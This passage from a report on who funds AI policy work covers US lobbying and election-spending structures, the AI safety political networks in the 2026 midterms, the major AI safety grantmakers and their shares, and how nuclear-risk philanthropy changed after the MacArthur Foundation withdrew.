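Individuals and companies can give a 501(c)(4) as much as they like. A private foundation can fund only the group's charitable work, such as a study, and must supervise the spending. The group doesn't have to name its donors to the public, and since 2020 it has not had to name most of them to the IRS either. When 501(c)(4)s spend on elections, critics call them "dark money" groups.

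### Super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision let companies and unions spend without limit on elections, and a lower court then removed the limits on gifts to groups that spend independently.

The Federal Election Commission's guide *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* says that a super PAC may accept gifts of any size from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees. It may not take money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations. The ban on foreign money affects this field because some of its large donors, such as the Estonian Jaan Tallinn, are not American. Charities cannot give to super PACs either, so foundations and donor-advised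 funds are also excluded. Gifts to super PACs are not tax-deductible.

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. But a donor can be another organisation, and the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* warns that reports do not necessarily reveal where the money originally came from. If a 501(c)(4) gives $1 million, the super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as the donor, and the people who funded the gift stay anonymous.

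| Form | Lobbying | Elections | Tax deduction | Donors public? | Who can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | None | Yes | Usually not | Almost anyone |
| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Some | No | No | Individuals and companies; foundations for charitable work only |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | No | Yes, but the original source may not be | US individuals, most companies, unions, 501(c)(4)s |

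People can also give directly to a candidate, up to $3,500 for each election. The campaign controls this money, so it can hire staff or pay for a rally, whereas a super PAC must guess what the candidate needs. Transformer counted 302 such gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, totaling more than $880,000.

### Why many groups work in pairs

The Center for AI Safety and the CAIS Action Fund are a typical pair. The Center is a charity that uses deductible gifts and foundation grants for research and training, while the Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies with gifts donors cannot deduct. In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by charities and noted that a charity could set up a 501(c)(4) affiliate to lobby for it.

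A charity and its 501(c)(4) affiliate can share an office, a name and employees, but they need separate bank accounts and records. The affiliate also has to pay its share of the costs, so that the charity doesn't subsidise lobbying with deductible gifts. If a policy analyst spends four days a week on research and one day asking senators to co-sponsor a bill, the charity pays 80 per cent of her salary and the affiliate pays 20 per cent.

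Pairing a charity with a lobbying affiliate means paying lawyers and accountants, so a new group with three employees may decide to wait. The affiliate also has to find individuals or companies willing to give without a tax deduction, and only a small share of AI safety funding goes to lobbying.

### Britain and the European Union

British law uses a test of purpose instead of a spending formula. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets a charity campaign for a change in the law if the change would further its charitable purpose, so a medical charity can lobby for a ban on a dangerous product. But a charity cannot exist mainly to change the law, and it cannot support a political party. A think tank that studies AI risk and sometimes recommends legislation can therefore be a charity, while a group founded to obtain a ban on superintelligence would probably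 have to be an ordinary nonprofit company. That group could not claim Gift Aid, through which the government adds 25p to each pound a taxpayer gives to a charity.

Britain has no separate tax on lobbying by foundations, so a British foundation can fund a campaign directly if the campaign serves the foundation's charitable purposes. Under election law, a group that spends more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning in the year before a general election must register with the Electoral Commission.

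The European Union has no charity law of its own, so an organisation in Brussels takes its legal form and tax treatment from a member state, often Belgium. A group must join the EU's Transparency Register before it can meet commissioners or senior officials. A registered nonprofit may lobby as much as it likes, but it must report its budget and name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of that budget. In the United States, by contrast, a 501(c)(4) must report what it spends on federal lobbying but can usually keep its donors secret.

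### Public First Action and its donors

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safety rules, is an example of the American rules in practice. Brad Carson, the Democrat who leads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded it in late 2025. It has three attached super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

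In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group (Anthropic, 2026). The company said that most existing political money was going to opponents of regulation, and that it wanted transparency rules for AI developers, export controls on chips, and no federal override of state laws unless Congress passed something stronger. In July it gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election.

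Other donors paid for the election work. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the 501(c)(4) had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by April. None of that could have been Anthropic's money, so it came from donors the group has not named. Some individuals gave directly to the super PACs, which had to identify them. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a tracker of federal filings, lists more than $3 million from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

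The anonymous share is probably much larger than $5.5 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that at the end of June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. It also cites a source who said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first gift. Subtracting Anthropic's $20 million and the gifts from named individuals leaves more than $55 million. Public First Action could have spent much of that on lobbying and public education, and outsiders cannot tell how much went to elections.

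Anthropic's condition also restricts election spending less than it seems to. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift would have freed that money for elections. The condition would have had its full effect only if the other donors' money was going to elections anyway. Similarly, a 501(c)(4) that must keep election work below half of its spending under the primary-activity rule can do more of it when it also spends $40 million on education.

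### The dispute over undisclosed donors

Transformer called the arrangement ironic because Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open and lists accountability and transparency as its top issue. Transformer is itself funded from within the field, with Coefficient Giving as its main donor. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the network under his own name, replied that the structure "seems pretty standard". The group said it does not comment on its donors.

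Cohen is right about Washington practice, and donors can have reasons to want privacy. An employee of an AI company, for example, might not want her employer to know that she is giving money to support regulation. But voters also have an interest in knowing who the donors are. Anthropic's rivals would also have to obey the rules that Public First supports, and some critics think those rules would help Anthropic's business. Anthropic denies this and says that good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. To judge between them, a voter would need to know how much of the remaining money came from people with Anthropic shares.

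The network on the other side is more open about its donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, supports light federal regulation that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). These names are public because the donors gave directly to the super PACs.

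Leading the Future, a super PAC network, has its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which runs advertisements about legislation and doesn't have to disclose its donors (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). In May 2026 the watchdog Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that two of the network's super PACs had paid suppliers through shell companies to hide their spending (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

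Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies and investors that gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The watchdog argues that a few rich donors on either side drown out everyone else, so one network doesn't simply balance the other. It wants stricter disclosure and, eventually, an end to unlimited spending.

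### What the networks spent in 2026

Public First said it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit, while Citation Needed counts $23.3 million in 14 races from federal filings. Some of the difference may be spending that the tracker had not yet recorded. Some may be issue advertisements. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* explains that a 501(c)(4) can run these without telling viewers to vote for anyone. The filings do not explain the difference, so the only support for the larger figure is the group's own statement.

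| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections) | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million |
| Midterm spending reported by NDTV Profit | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Election spending in Citation Needed's tracker | $23.3 million | $37.3 million |
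| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The amounts for Leading the Future also differ, though by less. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports $37.3 million of spending for or against candidates in 50 races. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

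Much of the advertising had little to do with AI. One advertisement for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, quoted President Trump's praise of her. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) described the text of such advertisements as generic. Avoiding AI is sensible if the aim is to elect a friendly legislator, because voters may care more about drug prices. But it also makes a victory weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

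### Why the win rates do not measure effect

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races, compared with 59 per cent for Public First's. Two of Leading the Future's 48 races, including the Mississippi Senate race, had no declared winner when NDTV Profit counted, but they could change its rate by only about four percentage points, too little to close the gap.

Comparing win rates reveals almost nothing about which network spent its money better. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win without help. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning before it spent anything, and the other eight each had a 40 per cent chance. On average, about 41 would have won without its money, the same number that actually won. These odds are invented, but they show that the network's record is consistent with its money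 having had no effect.

A seat that is safe for one party can still have a hard-fought primary. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, citing an analysis by *The New York Times*, puts the two networks' spending in safe seats at $52.6 million by September and says that many of these seats had intense contests within the party. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that most of the networks' primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt. But only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

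Even in a contested race, it is hard to tell whether spending changed the result. In a Montana Republican primary, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 on advertisements for one candidate, who won by 30 points. The loser blamed the money. The advertisements may well have helped, but a candidate who won by that much could have been well ahead before they ran.

National politics also affected the results. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to anger about data centres. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also unhappy about prices and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Leading the Future spent about $5 million in South Carolina to help a Republican senator, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called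 her "Data Center Darline". The money might have been useless, or not enough to overcome a bad year for Republicans, or it might even have helped her opponent.

The best way to measure the spending's effect would be to compare similar close races with and without it, but the networks chose their races for political reasons and few were close. A win rate also leaves out the candidates a network tried to defeat.

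The most expensive of those attempts was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan reports, so the industry did not obviously gain a friendlier vote in Congress.

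The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised people who support AI regulation, according to NDTV Profit, and many OpenAI employees objected. Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million. But a legislator in another state who saw $8 million spent against Bores may have decided not to sponsor an AI bill, an effect that election results would not show.

The winners' actions in office matter more than their number, and some have already disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote AI laws in their states and are much more likely to introduce bills it wants.

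Those bills would still have to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and survive a possible veto. Leading the Future needs to stop them at only one of these stages, and a few grateful legislators in safe seats may be enough to do that.

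## Who funds policy work on AI risk

Research institutes, fellowships and lobbying groups that work on AI policy depend mainly on grants, and a few funders provide most of the money. Manifund, an online funding platform, keeps a list of funders in AI safety, which includes technical research as well as policy. The table gives Manifund's figures for 1 November 2026, many of which are best guesses from public information.

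| Funder | Whose money | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Its own funds | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
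| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Six smaller funders | Various | 17 | 98 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

### Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving and its predecessors have given to causes ranging from malaria to farm animal welfare. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that she and her husband are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune.

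AI receives a growing share of funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the places where they work). Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million it committed in August. The table's figure for 2025 is higher because Manifund added up two public lists of grants, one of which covers $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

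The biggest grants Coefficient Giving has announced in 2026 are for technical work. Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), received $160 million. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, is getting $68 million over three years.

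Policy groups usually receive much less. A call for AI governance proposals that closed in January 2026 covered policy, law and international coordination, and the typical grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years (*Request for Proposals*). Coefficient Giving can give well above that to create a particular institution, as it did with the $55 million that started CSET. It recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so the policy budget may grow.

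### The other large funders

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises donors who can give at least $1 million a year. The $200 million in the table for 2026 is a target from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down.

Small donors contribute very little by comparison. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to Longview's public fund, or about $690 each. Coefficient Giving gave away $1.5 million for work on AI and related risks every day and a half, on average. Longview is now closing the fund.

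SFF has an unusually explicit policy agenda. Tallinn, its founding donor, wants to restrict AI through certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also supports constructive projects, such as AI for health care. The fund's main round for 2026 recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, nearly twice the previous year's total. Almost all the growth came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor and put in $29.0 million. Tallinn's share was $34.1 million, about what he gave in 2025.

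Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that began in 2019, is interested in preventing the misuse of AI, in cooperation between advanced AI systems, and in whether such systems could have welfare. AI governance is its only named AI programme. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes, including animal welfare and democracy, so the table probably overstates what it will spend on AI.

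The Astralis Foundation, which focuses on Asia and Europe, pools money so that no single donor dominates. It refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. By August 2026, it had raised more than $60 million that year. AISTOF is almost a one-person operation. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started it in 2023 to fill funding gaps too urgent for slower funders, and has made more than 150 grants. A policy group with three weeks to respond to a bill could use such fast funding, but AISTOF has no open application.

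The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become the second-largest funder on the list. Its "AI resilience" programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. None of these is policy work as such, though a grant for biological defence could pay for a study of DNA screening. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It had not published the recipients by November, so the table's $250 million is a rough guess.

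The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which isn't in the table, made eight grants in 2025, worth $7.1 million in total. The largest was $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. FLI also runs its own campaigns, so its grants are a poor measure of its influence on the policy debate.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money is a simple division:

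2025: 409 / 566 ≈ 72%

2026: 1,000 / 1,852 ≈ 54%

The fall in Coefficient Giving's share, from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026, may overstate how quickly funding is spreading to new sources, because the 2025 figures mostly describe grants already made and the 2026 figures are largely plans. Coefficient Giving's 2026 share rises to 62 per cent if we exclude the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, for which the foundation has not yet named any recipients.

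Gaps in the list, however, make Coefficient Giving's share look too large. The list has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If Astralis had spent $30 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share for the year would have been 69 per cent. Some money also appears twice. Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants and has its own row in Manifund's list. Manifund judges that such overlaps don't change the overall picture, and the amounts are small enough to support that.

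The field has fewer donors than funding organisations. Moskovitz's money reaches it through Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Tallinn is also a donor to that round. At the launch in July 2026, Moskovitz's contribution was put at about $5 million. Adding this and his SFF money to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion brings the total to $1.034 billion, or 56 per cent of the 2026 list.

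That sum wrongly treats all of Coefficient Giving's money as the couple's. In 2025 the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes, including over $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If other donors also supplied a fifth of its AI grants, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the 2025 list would be about 58 per cent instead of 72.

Moskovitz's gift to SFF hardly changes the percentages, but it matters to an organisation that Coefficient Giving, which he also funds, has turned down. SFF used to be the obvious place to find a different donor. Different people evaluate the applications there, so the organisation still gets a second opinion, but Moskovitz provided 46 per cent of the money in the 2026 round.

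### How much pays for policy work

All these totals combine policy with technical research, and Manifund's list doesn't separate them. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes each grant, so anyone can sort its 2025 round by recipient. The 88 grants in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* add up to $34.3 million.

For this estimate, a recipient counts as "clearly policy" if it mainly researches, proposes or lobbies for AI rules, advises governments, or helps them reach agreements. It counts as "partly policy" if it combines this with other work, or if it mainly tries to influence public debate about AI.

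| Category | Examples | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly policy | AI Policy Institute, RAND's technology and security centre, GovAI, IAPS, Encode | 18 | $9.7 million | 28% |
| Partly policy | AI Futures Project, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research | 18 | $8.8 million | 26% |
| Other | Alignment research, DNA-screening software, forecasting, training | 52 | $15.9 million | 46% |

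On this count, between 28 and 54 per cent of the round went to AI policy. The range is wide mainly because a few large grants were only partly for policy. The three examples in the "partly policy" row received $4.8 million in total, and counting them as policy would raise the lower figure from 28 to 42 per cent. The AI Futures Project, for example, publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, which officials read but which aren't proposals for laws.

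Nearly all the grants are general support, so the Center for AI Safety, for example, could spend its $289,000 on research or on briefings for officials. Some of the money may never arrive, because SFF promised $9.7 million of the whole round as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors give too. GovAI had to find matching gifts to receive $696,000 of its $756,000.

Much less of the round went to lobbying. The three recipients that work mainly on legislation (the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project) received $1.7 million, or 5 per cent of the total.

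The share of Coefficient Giving's funding that goes to policy is harder to measure. A list of 25 grants it made under its former name, Open Philanthropy, gives amounts for 24. These are mostly from early 2025 and total $27.9 million. Eight are clearly for policy and account for half the money. Including general support for Epoch AI and a study of AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raises the share to 78 per cent. But the sample is small, and one $5.4 million grant to Oxford's AI governance initiative makes up about a fifth of the total.

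Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical safety research in 2025, which is 38 per cent of the $409 million in Manifund's table. Policy must have received less than the remaining share of about 62 per cent, which also includes security and training. The early grants were probably unrepresentative, since a large call for technical proposals helped to more than triple the technical budget during the year.

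If SFF's proportions held for the whole $566 million, policy work on AI would have received between $160 million and $305 million in 2025. The lower end is easier to believe, because GovAI, LawAI and Horizon, three well-established organisations, together spend about $22 million a year, and few others are as large. However, funders often record a grant in full in the year they award it, while the recipient spends it over two or three years, so a year's grants can be much larger than its spending when the field is growing.

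A better estimate would sort every funder's grants by subject. Manifund's public database, Trace, could make this possible, but AI software assigned most of its subject labels, and some may be wrong. Trace also uses guesses for funders that don't report their donations. For AISTOF, it lists individual grants for only 9 per cent of the estimated total, so nobody outside the fund can tell how much of its money goes to policy.

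### Foundations that come from other causes

Moskovitz, Tuna and many of Coefficient Giving's early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. Many of the organisations they fund share this background. Other foundations came to AI from civil rights, labour or the defence of democracy, and most of them care more about how companies and governments already use AI than about a future catastrophe.

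The largest such effort in the United States is Humanity AI, a coalition whose members include the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. *Humanity AI's First $18M*, an article by Granted AI, which sells grant-finding software, puts the coalition's total commitment at $500 million. The coalition's first joint grants, totalling more than $18 million, went to projects on democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Granted AI notes that the coalition has no programme for technical alignment work.

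In Europe, 14 foundations pool money in the European AI & Society Fund, which began in 2020 and supports 30 organisations. Its review, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, describes foundation money as valuable because it lets groups work on policy independently of corporate interests. The review also finds that far more groups want to do this work than the fund can support.

These foundations and the funders in Manifund's table often want different laws. A civil rights funder might pay for a campaign for a law making employers who use AI to reject job applications explain each rejection and test the software for racial bias. That law would do nothing about an AI system that helped someone design a virus. Tallinn might instead fund a campaign to require licences for training the most powerful models, which would not cover the employers' software.

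Laws that protect whistleblowers at AI companies or require the companies to report serious accidents could serve both purposes. Organisations can also move from one set of concerns to the other, as Encode did. For them, the civil rights foundations are one of the few large sources of money that do not depend on donors who made fortunes in technology and have a long-standing interest in AI safety.

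So far these foundations have given little to work on catastrophic risks. The Packard Foundation, another member of Humanity AI, is an exception. Packard's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, in 2025 and 2026, totaling $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists.

### What governments and AI companies pay for

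Governments fund research on making AI systems safe much more readily than they fund campaigns for laws. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and AISTOF. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI models.

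Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that philanthropy can build expertise before a government is ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the experts. He added that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. This is a fair argument for funding technical groups, but someone still has to persuade a legislature to create the regulator.

AI companies' grants also go mainly to technical work. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be winding it down.

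The main exception is Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, which is more than SFF recommended to all its recipients in 2025. It does not appear in Manifund's table, which leaves out political giving. Anyone who looked only at grants would therefore miss one of the largest sums spent on AI policy in 2026.

### The money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. At the offering price, those shares were worth $112 billion, about 200 times the total in Manifund's table for 2025.

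Hardly any of this money has reached a nonprofit yet.

| Source | Promise | Value | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the offering price | The founders can withdraw the pledge |
| Anthropic | 5% of its shares, for a new Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation | The fund is new and its value moves with the share price |
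| Anthropic's employees | No common pledge; the company matches gifts up to 3 to 1 | Unknown | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $1 billion over a year, for all its programmes | $815 million announced by late September 2026 | It had paid out nearly $200 million |

The 80% giving pledge by Anthropic's founders rose in value by about $33 billion in a few weeks because the company's share price rose. A fall in the price would shrink it just as fast. In October, the founders' shares were worth $99 billion at the last private price, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). In its own filing, the company calls the pledge voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

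Pledges in this field have failed before. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the figure is no longer on the fund's website. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL for *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to move faster than earlier donors because they see great danger and great promise in the technology. At least one of Anthropic's founders planned to make a donation within weeks of the company's IPO.

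In the best-known forecast, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of new charitable assets, and that donors would spend a tenth of that, or $37 billion, each year. Berger compared an annual sum of around $40 billion to four or five Gates Foundations. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts roughly the same figures for assets and rate of spending as reasonable guesses, but warns that both are highly uncertain because they depend on the value of two volatile companies and on donors who have never done this before.

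Most of the money will probably go to other causes, since the donors are also interested in global health, poverty and animals. But even 1 per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion would come to $370 million a year for AI policy work, more than the highest estimate above for 2025. Coefficient Giving says this is partly why it is expanding its grantees now. An organisation needs time to hire and plan, so one that is still small when a large gift arrives may not be able to use it well.

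The form of the gifts will also affect which organisations benefit. Many employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds before choosing a charity. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of that a year, because nothing forces donors to decide. Because of the limits on what these funds can support, the new money will reach research institutes much more easily than groups that try to get laws passed, unless donors keep some of their shares outside the funds.

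## Who funds policy work on nuclear and biological risk

Private donors worldwide give about $45 million a year to reduce nuclear risk, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than three times that amount to biosecurity between January and September 2026. Nuclear policy groups get most of their money from foundation grants, and one of their two largest foundation funders stopped giving in 2023. Work on biological risk depends much more on government funding.

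### Private money for nuclear work

The Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, has published several counts of grants in its field. Its *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010) reports $75.6 million over two years for controlling weapons, mainly nuclear ones. The *Peace and Security Funding Index* reports nuclear grants of $29.8 million in 2013 (2016 edition, with Foundation Center) and $48.1 million in 2017 (2019 edition, with Candid). The other figures for 2016 to 2021 come from the group's online map of grants, as copied into a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The last row is Longview's estimate.

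| Year | Private grants for nuclear work ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2008–2009 (yearly average) | 38 |
| 2013 | 30 |
| 2016 | 46 |
| 2017 | 48 or 73 |
| 2018 | 84 |
| 2019 | 50 |
| 2020 | 34 |
| 2021 | 27 |
| 2026 | about 45 |

The two figures for 2017 differ by $25 million, perhaps because foundations reported some grants late. Late reporting would also make 2020 and 2021 look too low. The peaks are unreliable because funders record multi-year grants all at once. MacArthur's peace and security grants fell from $34.2 million in 2008 to $15.5 million in 2009, largely because it had approved several large multi-year grants in 2008. The counts also leave out gifts from individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had a budget of $17–18 million when GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015) appeared, got most of its money from sources other than foundations.

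Even so, the table shows no lasting growth. US prices have risen by about half since 2009, so $45 million now buys less than $38 million did then.

### Why the MacArthur Foundation left

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had supported nuclear work since the 1980s. Alexandra Toma, who led the Peace and Security Funders Group, used the group's data to estimate that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors spent each year, or 32 per cent (*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, 2022). MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45 per cent.

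In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear risk one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with an end date. It aimed to stop countries producing the enriched uranium and plutonium needed for bombs, and to eliminate existing stocks. It set a deadline of 2025 for strengthening the system of nuclear treaties and norms, and of 2030 for governments to negotiate an agreement on the materials.

The foundation hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to judge whether it was on course. Its report, *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), examined a programme that had made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations. The consultants interviewed and surveyed grantees and outside experts, and commissioned an analysis of how members of Congress talked about nuclear weapons.

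The evaluators found modest successes. Grantees had contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to a decision to fund research on submarine fuel that would be much harder to turn into a bomb. They had also kept unofficial talks going between rival countries. But the treaty system was weaker in 2020 than in 2015, and the evaluators saw no sign that it was becoming stable enough for an agreement on materials. They attributed much of this to the Trump administration, which placed little value on existing treaties.

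At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to stop funding work on nuclear risk. *Nuclear Challenges* explains that neither the foundation's grants nor the political situation offered a "line-of-sight" to the goals for 2025 and 2030. When the foundation published the evaluation, it warned that it would be a misuse to read it as a judgment on the wider field or on its grantees' work in general.

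Several grantees thought the test was unreasonable. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* that people had been trying to end production of these materials since the 1960s, so nobody should have expected a transformation in five or ten years. He has a good case, because the evaluation showed that MacArthur would probably miss targets it had chosen for itself but did not assess whether the grants lowered the risk of nuclear war enough to justify $15 million a year. A donor would most want to know that before leaving. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, defended the decision to leave on more general grounds, saying that a foundation that never ends a programme cannot change with the times or support new groups.

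### The final grants and what followed

The MacArthur Foundation told its nuclear grantees in February 2021 that it would stop funding the field. It spent about $30 million on final grants over the next three years, as much as it usually gave the field in two. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes where most of the money went. Ten established organisations shared $12.8 million in flexible support, and 13 groups received $5.5 million to bring new kinds of people into the field. Another $4.3 million paid for research questioning deterrence, the theory that countries avoid nuclear war because they fear retaliation, and $3.1 million went to work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

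Nearly half of the ten established organisations had found some replacement money by the time the interviews ended in July 2024, but most of the ten still doubted they could carry on as before. A couple spoke of a crisis, and a couple were confident. A few grantees working on recruitment said women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. This evidence is limited because MacArthur commissioned the evaluation and the interviews ended only months after its final round of grantmaking.

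How much MacArthur's withdrawal hurt an organisation depended on its other funders. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that his group was stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who then ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the withdrawal disruptive. Toma identified a cluster of groups that were the most exposed because they had few other large funders.

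She also predicted that the field's total income would fall only from $47 million to $42 million, because Longview was starting a nuclear fund and expected it to give about $10 million a year. Longview's current estimate of $45 million is close to her prediction. She predicted a massive loss of experts too, with "very high confidence". The 2024 evaluation mentions people leaving but does not count them.

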